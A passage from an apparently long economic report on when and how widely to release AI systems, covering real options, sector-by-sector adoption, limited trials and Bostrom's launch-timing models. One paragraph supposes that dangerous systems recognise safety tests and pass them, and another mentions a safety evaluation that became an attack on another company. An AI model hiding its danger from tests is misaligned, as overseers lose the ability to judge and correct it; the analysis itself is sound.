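These differences can reverse the decision. Change two figures in the two-period example, so that the chance of danger is 50% and the developer can withdraw the model with remaining control of 0.75. The best results are then:

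| How the truth becomes known | Release now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns it | −2.5 | 0 | Never release |
| It arrives with time | 27.5 | 30 | Wait |
| Only use reveals it | 27.5 | 0 | Release, then withdraw if dangerous |

The danger is the same in every row. A developer that says it needs real-world evidence is making the claim in the last row, and the strength of that claim depends on how well the developer can withdraw the model after release. If remaining control were 0, releasing now would be worth −10 even if use revealed everything.

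Research is a third option and is usually better than full release. In the original example, a developer should pay up to 20 for research that would reveal the truth during the wait. Some of that research would help every developer, so each has a reason to let the others pay for it.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a related choice for companies that buy AI systems. A company can install a system fully, run a limited pilot, or wait for better technology. Greater uncertainty about future AI makes both waiting and the pilot more valuable but does not change the expected value of installing now. The pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of what the company learns exceeds the pilot's cost. So uncertainty alone does not justify a pilot, and a company has to identify what it would learn from one.

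Tewari also assumes that a company can abandon a pilot and lose no more than it paid. That is reasonable for software that handles invoices but less so for a dangerous model, as OpenAI found when one of its safety evaluations turned into an attack on another company. For such a model, the calculation has to include the harm the pilot might do as well as the money spent on it.

Pindyck's *Investments of Uncertain Cost* separates technical uncertainty, which disappears only as a project proceeds, from uncertainty about outside prices. A developer can wait to see whether chips become cheaper or whether a new law passes. But it has to train its next model to find out exactly what the model can do, although experiments on smaller models may narrow the range.

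### When the prospect of learning reduces caution

For all-or-nothing choices like the one in the two-period example, Arrow and Fisher's argument supports the intuition that someone who expects to know more next year should be more careful this year. That intuition can be wrong when the choice is one of degree.

An invented example shows why. A society has resources of 100 and sets some aside today to buy protection against AI next year. Of two protective technologies, one will turn each unit of resources into 1.5 units of protection and the other into 0.5, but nobody knows which is which. If the society won't find out before it buys, the safest plan is to split the money evenly, which yields one unit of protection for each unit saved. If it will find out, each unit saved yields 1.5. The society values spending today and protection next year equally, and each additional unit of either is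 worth less than the last, at a rate that depends on the society's relative risk aversion.

| Relative risk aversion | Saved if nobody will learn | Saved if the society will learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 60 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 45 |

Learning makes each unit of saving more productive, which is a reason to save more. But the society also needs fewer units for the same protection, so it can consume more today. At a risk aversion of 2, the second effect is stronger, so the prospect of better knowledge reduces precaution by a tenth.

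Larry Epstein's general theorem, published in 1980, gives a sufficient condition for determining whether expecting to learn more calls for more or less of an action today. The condition depends on how the action's marginal value varies with the decision-maker's possible later beliefs. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich applied this approach to the precautionary principle in 2000, in a model where consumption today adds to a possible future harm. With the standard utility function, in which relative risk aversion is constant, they found that expecting better information calls for more precaution only if relative risk aversion is below 1, though economists often assume it is above 1.

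So expecting to know more soon does not by itself support stricter limits on, say, how many people may use a model. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favourable to caution. It suggests that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, although it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. The effect also holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. A developer can apply this condition without estimating anyone's risk aversion, by asking whether bad news would be more useful before a step than after it, as is plainly the case for publishing weights.

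### Projects as chains of options to abandon

A developer pays for an AI project one stage at a time, using the results of each stage to decide whether to pay for the next. Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman analysed research projects of this kind in 1981 and showed that it can be worth starting a project that would lose money on average if the company had to finish it, because the company can use the early results to decide whether to continue.

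Suppose, again with invented figures, that training costs 30, payable in two instalments of 15. The finished model has a 60% chance of being safe. Releasing it earns 70 if it is safe and loses 100 if it is dangerous. A test at the halfway checkpoint detects half of the dangerous models, a final test detects the rest, and neither raises false alarms.

The project can be valued by working backwards from the end. If the model passes the checkpoint test, the chance that it is safe rises to 75%. Finishing it then costs 15 and brings an expected 52.5, since the final test will prevent any dangerous release, so the right to continue is worth 37.5. The project has an 80% chance of getting that far and the first instalment costs 15, so at the start it is worth 0.8 × 37.5 − 15 = 15.

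| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Train and release whatever happens | −28 |
| Abandon only after the final test | 12 |
| Abandon after either test | 15 |

The final test accounts for nearly all the improvement because, in this example, the model does no harm before release, so stopping earlier saves only the second instalment. If a dangerous model also caused harm of 30 during internal use before the final test, the checkpoint test would add 9 instead of 3.

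Staging can also discourage an early start. Majd and Pindyck studied construction projects that companies pay for in stages while the value of the finished project fluctuates for outside reasons. They found that a simple net-present-value rule could lead to gross overinvestment even at moderate levels of uncertainty, and that uncertainty discouraged investment more when spending was staged. Unlike building a factory, which doesn't reveal what its products will sell for, training a model reveals something about its abilities.

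In Roberts and Weitzman's result, the option to abandon a project justifies starting more dangerous projects, which is awkward for safety. In the example, a developer that could not stop would never begin. The tests make the project worthwhile only if the developer stops when they detect danger.

### Options that nobody exercises

Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal raised this objection to real-options analysis in 2004. As Tewari summarises it, a series of decisions is a real option only if the company has a credible right, a limited loss and a meaningful decision to make later. Many corporate projects don't meet the last requirement. Managers can always change the goal or try another approach, so no result proves that the project has failed, and the option to abandon it has no value if nobody will use it.

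AI development seems especially prone to this problem. After an alarm, a developer can retrain the model, add a filter, restrict access or rewrite the test. Each may be sensible, but a developer can do all of them and release the model without anyone having considered abandoning it.

The two-period example gives an idea of how credible the option to hold a model back must be. If g is the probability that the developer would hold the model back if it learned the model was dangerous, waiting is worth 12 + 30g. Waiting is therefore better than releasing now only if g is above one-third. Below that, a pause mostly delays the same release and loses the first period's benefits.

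The staged project has a stricter requirement. If the developer will heed both tests with probability g and otherwise ignore both, the project is worth 43g − 28, which is positive only if g is above about 65%. A developer that has raised money for a training run on the grounds that it can stop should be able to give a reason to believe g is that high, such as a model it has already cancelled.

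## Deciding how fast to widen use while learning about harm

A developer that releases an AI system, or a government that allows its release, can still choose how many people may use it and for what. Either might admit a few thousand testers, then some industries, then everyone. Economists have modelled this choice in several ways, and their advice conflicts mainly because they disagree about where evidence of harm comes from.

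### Adoption one sector at a time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors. Each sector starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. Four numbers describe the danger:

- **μ** is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen.
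- **λ** is the rate at which the disaster arrives if one is coming. At 0.05 a year, the average wait is 20 years.
- **η** is the probability that a sector using the new technology when disaster strikes cannot switch back.
- **δ** is the yearly damage in such a sector, as a multiple of what the new technology produces there. It varies between sectors.

Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that none is coming. After t such years, the odds of disaster, μ/(1 − μ), are e^(−λt) times their initial value. If μ starts at 20% and λ is 0.05, twenty such years reduce μ to 8.4%.

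A planner who cares about everyone's average outcome should switch a sector to the new technology when the extra output this year exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the rule is:

**Qₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]**

Qₙ and Qₒ are the yearly outputs of the new and old technologies, gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. On the right, μλ is the chance of a disaster this year. The bracket is what a stuck sector loses from then on, namely the old technology's output plus the damage in excess of what the new technology still produces. The planner is risk-neutral, so the caution comes from irreversibility and the prospect of learning, as with quasi-option value.

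### Forty years or sixty

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the rule with a discount rate of 4%, an old technology that grows by 2% a year, λ = 0.05, η = 0.5 and an initial μ of 20%. Damages are uniformly distributed between one and five times output, and the two technologies start out equally productive. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

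Rearranging the rule gives the highest damage at which a sector should switch:

**Highest acceptable δ = 1 + (ρ − gₙ) × [(1 − Qₒ/Qₙ)/(μλη) − (Qₒ/Qₙ)/(ρ − gₒ)]**

For the technology that grows by 2.6%, the path is:

| Quiet years | Chance of disaster (μ) | Lead of the new technology | Highest acceptable δ | Sectors that should have switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 13% | 1.13 | 3% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 20% | 2.16 | 29% |
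| 40 | 3.3% | 27% | 4.10 | 78% |

In year 30, for example, a sector where δ is 2 should switch, because the gain is 16.5% of its output and the expected loss is 15.0%. A sector where δ is 3 should wait, because the expected loss is 24.4%. No sector should switch before about year 18, but after that adoption accelerates.

These dates are illustrative, and the inputs are old. The growth rates draw on a 2023 forecast by Chui and colleagues, and the chance of disaster is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a 2022 survey of AI experts. The model also requires output growth from the new technology to stay below the discount rate, so it cannot represent AI that makes output grow by more than 4% a year. It also assumes that nobody has adopted the technology at the start, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch.

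The dates are less useful than how they change with η, the share of sectors that cannot switch back. If η were 10% instead of 50%, the planner should have switched 78% of all sectors by year 20 and the rest soon after year 22. In this model, 1 − η represents remaining control, so raising control from 0.5 to 0.9 roughly halves the time to full adoption.

### Why faster progress can slow adoption

There are two reasons to spread a better technology more slowly. First, damage grows with the technology's abilities. At a 4% discount rate, a permanent net loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 71 times the first year's loss, but one that grows by 3.8% has a present value of 500 times. Second, when a technology will bring enormous benefits for a very long time, delaying it by a few years gives up only a small part of them.

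The faster technology starts earlier in the example, at about year 9, because it soon becomes much more productive than the old one. The slower technology overtakes it in adoption at about year 22.

This result depends on whether damage grows as the technology improves. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) repeats the exercise with fixed damages, and there faster growth speeds up adoption and the whole process is much quicker. Faster growth also speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. The result therefore applies to dangers such as cyberattacks, where a more capable model can do more harm, but not to every drawback of AI.

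Tewari reaches a similar conclusion about a company's private interests, even when there is no disaster to avoid. Rapid progress can justify postponing a full installation because a better system will soon be available.

### Why firms switch too soon

Private firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model follow the same rule as the planner, but count only the damage that they themselves would suffer. In their illustration, a firm counts the square root of the true damage, so damage of four times output feels like two. Applying the formula gives these adoption rates:

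| Year | Best, 2.6% growth | Firms, 2.6% growth | Best, 3.8% growth | Firms, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| 40 | 78% | 100% | 30% | 97% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% |

A tax can correct this if the government sets each sector's tax equal to the expected damage that firms ignore. For a sector where the true damage is 4 and the firm counts 2, the tax in the slower-growth case starts at 71% of output and falls to 19% by year 30, as a disaster comes to seem less likely. But the government would have to know the damages in every sector.

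A uniform tax is simpler, but it can only delay adoption, not change the order in which firms adopt. That order may be wrong. Spreading disinformation could be profitable for a social media company and disastrous for democracy, so the company might be among the first to adopt the technology when it should be among the last. If the order is the exact reverse of what is best for society, the best uniform tax keeps every sector out until a certain date and then lets them all in at once.

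Acemoglu and Lensman's alternative is a "regulatory sandbox", which bars the most dangerous sectors from adopting the technology until a set date and lets the others choose. (The term more often means a supervised trial with a limited number of users.) Their sandbox can change the order of adoption, and they prove that a well-chosen one always improves on no regulation when firms ignore part of the damage. It usually falls short of the ideal, and combining it with a tax works better than either alone. This suggests checking a frontier model separately before it enters each kind of use, because it could be ready to draft advertisements long before it is ready to run a power grid.

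### Evidence that arrives without use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They make this assumption for simplicity, and justify it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

The illustration relies heavily on this assumption. In the slower-growth case, nobody uses the technology for 18 years, yet the estimated chance of disaster falls from 20% to 9%. If evidence came only from use, the estimate would stay at 20%. Under the same rule, the first sector would then wait until about year 37, when the new technology would be 25% more productive than the old one. A sensible planner would not follow the rule that far, because letting a few sectors adopt the technology early would provide evidence for the rest. Acemoglu and Lensman name such experiments as a topic for future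 work.

This assumption is reasonable for dangers that testers can investigate directly, such as a model's ability to find software flaws, but much less reasonable for AI's effects on elections or schools.

A second difficulty is that μ stays a single number while the technology keeps changing, so a quiet decade with weak models lowers the estimated danger of the strong ones that follow. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models the development of AI instead of its adoption, safety knowledge loses value as capability advances. At one setting, each unit gain in capability halves the value of existing knowledge, so only an eighth remains after three units. Stronger models may also make safety research more productive, which is a reason to leave some of it for later, though postponing it leaves the earlier models less protected.

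Reassurances about AI harm can quickly become outdated. In June 2026, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) judged the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development premature in hindsight, partly because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. The attack on Hugging Face during OpenAI's testing came the next month. The lack of significant harm from earlier models had been weak evidence against such an attack, although one attack is not a disaster in Acemoglu and Lensman's sense.

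### If only use reveals the harm

Gans makes the opposite assumption, that people learn about harm by using AI. In his two-period model, a planner first chooses what share of the possible use to allow. Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share allowed, so allowing a tenth of the possible use gives a one in ten chance.

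Suppose, with invented figures, that b is 1, d is 4 and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. If learning were impossible, the planner would allow AI only if the chance of harm were below 25%. Now suppose the chance is 35%, but use reveals whether AI is harmful and the planner can then stop it. Full use loses an expected 0.4 in the first period. But use continues in the 65% of cases where AI proves harmless, which adds an expected 0.585 in the second period. Full use is therefore worthwhile, and would be at any chance of harm below 39%.

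Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", in which researchers find evidence at a fixed rate regardless of use, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Suppose a lab has an even chance of detecting harm during the first period. The best share of use to allow in that period is then:

| How people learn | 20% chance of harm | 27% chance of harm | 35% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| They learn nothing | 100% | 0% | 0% |
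| In a lab, and use is reversible | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| In a lab, and use is irreversible | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Through use, which is reversible | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Through use, which is irreversible | 69% | 45% | 0% |

These values come from maximising Gans's payoff equation directly, because some thresholds in his January 2024 manuscript do not match it. They follow the pattern he describes, in which the prospect of learning from irreversible use makes an optimistic planner more cautious (69% instead of 100%) but can make a pessimistic one bolder (45% instead of 0%).

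*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the paper it published, goes too far in concluding that there is no reason to delay where only real-world use can reveal harm. This holds only in the reversible case, and even there, ending the use of an AI system does not undo the damage it has already done. If d were 100 instead of 4, the planner should refuse to allow any use once the chance of harm exceeded about 1.9%.

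Gans also shows that preparing for harm can substitute for learning through reversible use. If better cybersecurity lowers d, discovering the danger early prevents less harm. When learning happens in the lab and use is irreversible, lowering d instead makes it safer to start use before the results are in.

The model gives little support to small trials. When use is reversible, the best choice is always full use or none, because the chance of discovering harm rises in proportion to use. Yet Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends more small-scale experiments to identify harms while people can still limit them. That advice is justified only if the first few users reveal disproportionately more about harm than later users do.

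### A limited trial with a decision at the end

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a developer who can release an AI system to a limited number of users, which they call beta testing, before releasing it to everyone. A trial with n users has a probability of (n/κ)^α of producing useful information, where κ is the number of users that guarantees it and α is less than 1. If α is 0.5, a trial with κ/100 users has a one in ten chance of producing useful information, and a trial with κ/4 users has an even chance.

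If the expected benefit to each user exceeds the expected harm to everyone, a planner should release the system to the whole population at once. Otherwise, the planner should run a trial with this many users:

**n = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ**

N is the population. Λ compares the expected gain per person from an informed release later with the expected net loss from each trial user now. Suppose, with invented figures, that N is 10 million, κ is 100,000, α is 0.5 and Λ is 0.01. The best trial then has 25,000 users, or 0.25% of the population, and a 50% chance of producing information. If Λ doubled, the best trial would grow to κ, or 100,000 users.

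In this model, some trial is always better than none when immediate release looks harmful, because the first few users provide so much information and a trial has no fixed cost. Guerreiro and colleagues note that if trials had a fixed cost, some systems would be neither tested nor released.

Without regulation, developers run trials that are too large, or skip them, because they ignore most of the harm to others and tend to be optimistic. Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024) also assumes that harm becomes apparent only through use, and finds that making firms liable for it often works better than restricting them in advance. Guerreiro and colleagues agree that charging developers for harm works if everyone has the same beliefs. But a developer that thinks its system is safe expects to pay almost nothing. A tax set in advance could correct for this only if the regulator knew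 what the developer believed, and the developer would gain by pretending to be more worried than it was. Liability is weaker still if the damage could exceed what the company can pay.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage solution. The regulator first allows full release or limits the number of users, then uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. This achieves the best outcome in their model without the regulator knowing the developer's beliefs, though it does need a good estimate of the harm. More than 50 financial regulators have adopted similar limited trials since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015. For AI, they cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026. It resembles the first stage, but Anthropic chose the limits itself.

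The model also requires that the developer can withdraw the system after the trial. Guerreiro and colleagues represent an irreversible release by giving the second period no weight, and a trial then has no purpose because nobody can act on the result. This case applies to a developer that sends an AI system's weights to a thousand testers, any of whom could copy them. A trial on the developer's own computers before it publishes the weights could still serve a purpose, because the developer can withdraw the system at that stage.

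### Using the models for a check before wide release

Each model supports a different kind of check. If laboratory evidence is good, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, the developer should test before admitting users and open the most dangerous uses last. If the developer can learn about harm only from use, a laboratory test is a poor basis for approval, and Gans's model supports early, large-scale use, provided that the developer can withdraw the system and the harm in the meantime is tolerable. If a few users would reveal most of what many would, the limited trial of Guerreiro and colleagues is better than either approach.

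A regulator may not know which of these is true. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) looks for rules that perform well even if the company learns in the worst possible way for the regulator. Under a simple tax on research, the worst case is a company that learns nothing for a while and then continues as long as no bad news arrives. A firm limit on quantity, which the regulator can raise or lower as its own view of safety changes, protects against this. *Technology Speed Limits*, in which people learn both by waiting and by using riskier technology, also favours limits that adapt. Such limits suit frontier AI because developers already cap how many people can use a new model.

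The developer can use the net-value formula to judge a proposed trial. In the running example, the check before public release has a sensitivity of 0.85 and remaining control of 0.60. Suppose a limited trial would raise sensitivity to 0.95 without changing false alarms or costs. The trial would be worthwhile only if remaining control stayed above about 0.54. If the trial let users copy the model or build it into systems that they could not easily change, the better evidence might not make up for the lost control.

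### Harms that a small trial cannot reveal

Some failures are too rare for a small trial to detect reliably. If a model causes serious harm to one user in 100,000, a trial with 25,000 users has a 22% chance of including at least one case. The developer would need about 300,000 users for a 95% chance.

Other harms appear too slowly for a short trial to detect. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore treat short-run harm as an unreliable guide to long-run harm. They cite experimental evidence that relying on AI for writing may weaken memory and engagement, effects that build up with repeated use. A one-month trial could show that users finish their work faster but miss what happens to their skills over five years.

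A trial can also include the wrong people, because companies usually give early access to customers they trust. Such a trial may reveal many honest mistakes but almost nothing about what criminals would do. Expert testers can imitate attackers, but there are few of them, and they stop testing when their contracts end.

The hardest harms to find are those that depend on how many people use the system. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless at first but changes behaviour more broadly once a company deploys it. Mass unemployment and political polarisation would also not show up among a few thousand scattered users. In the trial model, such harms correspond to the case where κ equals the whole population, so only full release is certain to produce the information.

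Small trials can also mislead by overstating harm. Gans suggests that generative AI might demotivate students at first by making it harder to assess their work, but later give them new, personalised ways to learn. A short trial could therefore delay a system that would prove beneficial.

For harms that depend on scale, who gets access may matter more than how many people do. Giving a model to every school in one town would show how teachers change their exams and how students respond to one another. Giving it to the same number of students spread across a country would reveal much less, because most of their classmates and teachers would carry on as before.

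## Deciding when to pause before launch

A limited trial works only if the developer can widen use in steps and withdraw a system that proves harmful. Neither may be possible with a system far more capable than people, in which case the developer would have to pick a launch date and accept the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom models this choice, counting only the interests of people now alive. Delay harms them because about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that such an AI might cure.

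### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model has two choices, to launch at once or never. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today can expect about 40 more years. After a successful launch, Bostrom assumes, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone immediately. If x is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when:

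**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97.1%**

Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. The 97% limit on acceptable risk depends heavily on how many years success would add to people's lives. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The result also compares launching only with never launching. A patient who would accept a 97% risk if the only alternative were no operation might still do much better by waiting for a more skilful surgeon.

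### When to stop waiting

Suppose that a launch today would fail with probability p, and that safety work reduces this risk at a rate k. People die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). Waiting a little longer has three effects, each measured here as a yearly rate and as a share of a 1,400-year life:

- The risk falls by kp.
- The average person has a chance m₀ of dying before the launch, and so loses a 1 − p chance of a long life.
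- Those who survive have lived a little longer in the meantime, which is worth m₁.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as kp + m₁ is greater than m₀(1 − p). Rearranging gives the risk at which to launch:

**p = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀)**

Bostrom's Appendix A reaches the same point by writing life expectancy as a function of the launch date and finding its maximum. From a starting risk p₀, the wait is:

**t = (1/k) × ln[p₀(k + m₀)/(m₀ − m₁)], or zero if this is negative**

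A yearly cut of 10% corresponds to k = −ln(0.9), or 0.105. For a starting risk of 50%, the formulas give:

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when risk falls to | Wait from 50% | Life expectancy with the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 700 years |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | 774 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 910 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 1,231 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1,330 years |

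Faster safety work makes it worth waiting for a lower risk, but the risk also reaches that level sooner. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait is therefore longest at an intermediate rate of progress, about 9.6 years when the risk falls by 7.5% a year. If the risk falls by less than about 2.3% a year, the developer should launch immediately, because the deaths during a delay would outweigh the gain in safety. With no safety progress, the formula gives the same 97% threshold as the simplest model.

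The formula also reveals a misprint in the table of waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The table gives 14.3 years for a risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the same wait as for a risk of 80%, but the correct figure is 31.4 years.

Bostrom then adds three assumptions, one at a time. People discount the future by 3% a year, life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, and each extra year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before. The waits from a 50% risk change as follows:

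| Assumptions | 1% yearly cut | 10% yearly cut | 50% yearly cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With discounting | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| With discounting and a better life | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| With all three | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

These assumptions hardly affect the best wait if safety work is fast. If it is slow, the best wait could be zero or 29 years, depending on how much people care about distant centuries, so a developer that expects slow safety progress gets little guidance from the model.

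People's interests also conflict in ways the average does not show. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the basic formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with ten years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the wait, because the old and the sick have the least time left and the least to lose. He rejects the opposite view, that life beyond about 70 adds little, on the grounds that old age would no longer bring illness and decline.

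### Pausing once the system exists

Safety work may not proceed at a constant pace. Before the final system exists, researchers can study only its predecessors, and they cannot be sure which methods will carry over. Afterwards they can run the real system in isolation, look for failures while slowly raising its abilities, and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, which fades once researchers have solved the easier problems. His multiphase model uses these rates:

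| Phase | Length | Yearly cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1: before the system exists | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2a: just after it exists | 0.3 years | 70% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2d | Indefinite | 2% |

A pause of 0.3 years at the start of the second phase removes 30% of the risk. The same pause during the first phase, when risk falls by 5% a year, removes 1.5%. About 0.75% of people die during either pause, so the later one removes roughly 20 times as much risk for the same number of deaths.

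Bostrom uses all three extra assumptions to calculate the best pause in eight scenarios. The table shows six of them. Its risks are for a launch today, before any first-phase safety work. "Ordinary progress" is the yearly cut in risk during phases 1 and 2c.

| Years until the system exists | Ordinary progress | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
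| 0 | 10% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 5% | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 5% | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 5% | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 10% | None | None | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

The same few waits recur because safety progress slows at 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years. Each time it slows, k drops and the acceptable risk jumps. If ordinary progress is 5%, the basic formula puts the acceptable risk at about 2% in phase 2a, 8% in phase 2b and 32% in phase 2c. A risk that starts at 50% has fallen to 26% by the end of phase 2b, which is too high to launch during that phase but low enough once phase 2c begins. Applied this way, the basic formula reproduces every wait that Bostrom gives for the first scenario.

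So a short pause can still end in a dangerous launch. In this example, the developer launches with a 26% chance of killing everyone, because further safety work has become slow.

Bostrom also lets the developer shorten the first phase. If that phase would normally last five years with 5% progress, and the risk is 20% or 50%, the best plan is to build the system immediately and launch it 1.3 years later, which is 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But in the model, hurrying reduces safety only because the developer skips first-phase safety work. A rushed project might also produce a more dangerous system or have weaker security, and either could cancel the advantage.

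The pause may also be dangerous. If nearly finished systems made the world less safe and doubled the death rate, the best pause in the first scenario, with a risk of 80%, would fall from 6.3 years to 2.6. If medicine instead cut the death rate to its post-launch level without superintelligence, the best pause would lengthen to 18 years. Bostrom thinks deaths are more likely to rise than fall around the time of the pause, since new treatments need long trials. He gives no probability for a medical breakthrough, although a breakthrough would weaken the case for an early launch more than most of the assumptions he varies.

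### Letting test results set the date

In Bostrom's testing model, unlike the models so far, the developer doesn't know the risk. It is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, so the average is 50%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

Suppose first that the developer could run a test before any safety work. A system with a 1% risk would pass 99% of the time and one with a 99% risk only 1% of the time, so a pass makes the lower risks more likely. The expected risk after a pass is about 20%, which is the sum of p(1 − p) over the seven levels divided by the sum of 1 − p, or 0.685/3.5. A second pass lowers it to 12%. If the system fails the first test, the expected risk is 80%.

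If the only choice were to launch now or never, this test would be worth nothing, because even an expected risk of 80% is below the 97% threshold. Ten failures in a row would raise it only to 96%, and the developer would still launch.

The test becomes valuable when the developer can wait for safety work. In the basic model, if that work cuts risk by 10% a year, a developer without the test would wait 9.4 years. With the test, the developer would wait about six months after a pass and 14 years after a failure. Average life expectancy rises from 910 years to 972, so the expected value of sample information is 62 years of life per person.

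In Bostrom's model, the first test comes only after safety work has cut every possible risk by a fifth, which takes about two months in the first scenario. The average risk is then 40%, and a pass lowers it to 24%. A second pass, at about seven months, lowers it to 13%. The third test comes after 1.7 years and the fourth after six years, because tests depend on safety progress, which slows over time.

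The developer decides every 0.05 years, or about 18 days, whether to launch or wait. Appendix G finds the best decision for each date and set of beliefs by working backwards from a final date, so the launch date depends on results and isn't fixed in advance. In the first scenario, a system whose risk starts at 1% waits 1.4 years on average, one at 50% waits 4.9 years, and one at 99% waits 8.9 years. If the developer knew the risk, those waits would be zero, 1.3 and 6.3 years, so the 1% system waits only because the developer has to find out that it is safe.

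Bostrom compares this policy with the best fixed pause without tests:

| Years until the system exists | Ordinary progress | Average pause, without and with tests | Risk at launch, without and with tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.90 and 5.05 years | 22.9% and 20.6% | 3.58% |
| 0 | 10% | 6.30 and 4.23 years | 15.4% and 16.9% | 2.95% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.30 and 3.23 years | 20.2% and 17.3% | 1.31% |
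| 5 | 10% | 1.50 and 3.03 years | 15.1% and 11.5% | 1.71% |
| 10 | 5% | 1.30 and 2.05 years | 15.7% and 14.8% | 0.37% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.30 and 1.09 years | 9.1% and 9.1% | 0.45% |
| 20 | 5% | 1.30 and 0.93 years | 9.4% and 9.6% | 0.28% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.30 and 0.25 years | 4.2% and 4.2% | 0.06% |

Tests lengthen the average pause in four scenarios and shorten it in the other four. In the second row, they bring the launch forward by two years and slightly raise the average risk. People are still better off, because developers no longer delay the safer systems as long as the dangerous ones. A developer that judged its tests only by whether they reduced risk would miss this benefit.

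The gains in the first two rows are probably too large. Expected utility changes in proportion to the chance of catastrophe, so a developer without tests should treat seven equally likely risk levels that average 50% like a known risk of 50%. The best pauses for a known 50% risk are 1.3 and 4.1 years, but the comparison uses 3.9 and 6.3. Using the best pauses instead reduces the gains to about 2.3% and 2.1%.

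Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to weak tests, which are rare and cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. If the risk stayed constant, a developer that initially thought the two equally likely would need about 20 passes in a row to consider 10% ten times as likely as 20%. Tests would be worth more if they were more frequent or showed researchers what to fix.

The model also favours testing by assuming that a dangerous system never hides its danger. If systems at the three highest risk levels instead recognised the test and always passed, one pass before any safety work would leave the expected risk at 51%, slightly higher than before the test. Evidence on real tests also suggests that a developer should not assume a more dangerous system is more likely to fail.

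### Counting future generations

Human extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and Bostrom's models give this no weight. Binder's earlier model from 2021, which Bostrom cites, is close to the opposite extreme. The only objective in it is for humanity to survive to build a safe superintelligence. Individual deaths do not count, so the only drawback of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war, might wipe out humanity first.

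If that background risk is λ a year, Binder's condition is to wait as long as the chance of success grows by a larger proportion each year than λ. With a launch risk that falls at rate k, the developer should launch at:

**p = λ/(λ + k)**

This is almost Bostrom's formula, with extinction in place of individual death. The answers differ because about 2.5% of people die each year in Bostrom's model, while Binder's example puts the background risk of extinction at 0.1%. For a starting risk of 50% and a yearly cut of 10%, the two goals give:

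| Goal | Wait | Risk at launch | Life expectancy of people now alive | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest lives for people now alive | 9.4 years | 18.6% | 910 years | 81% |
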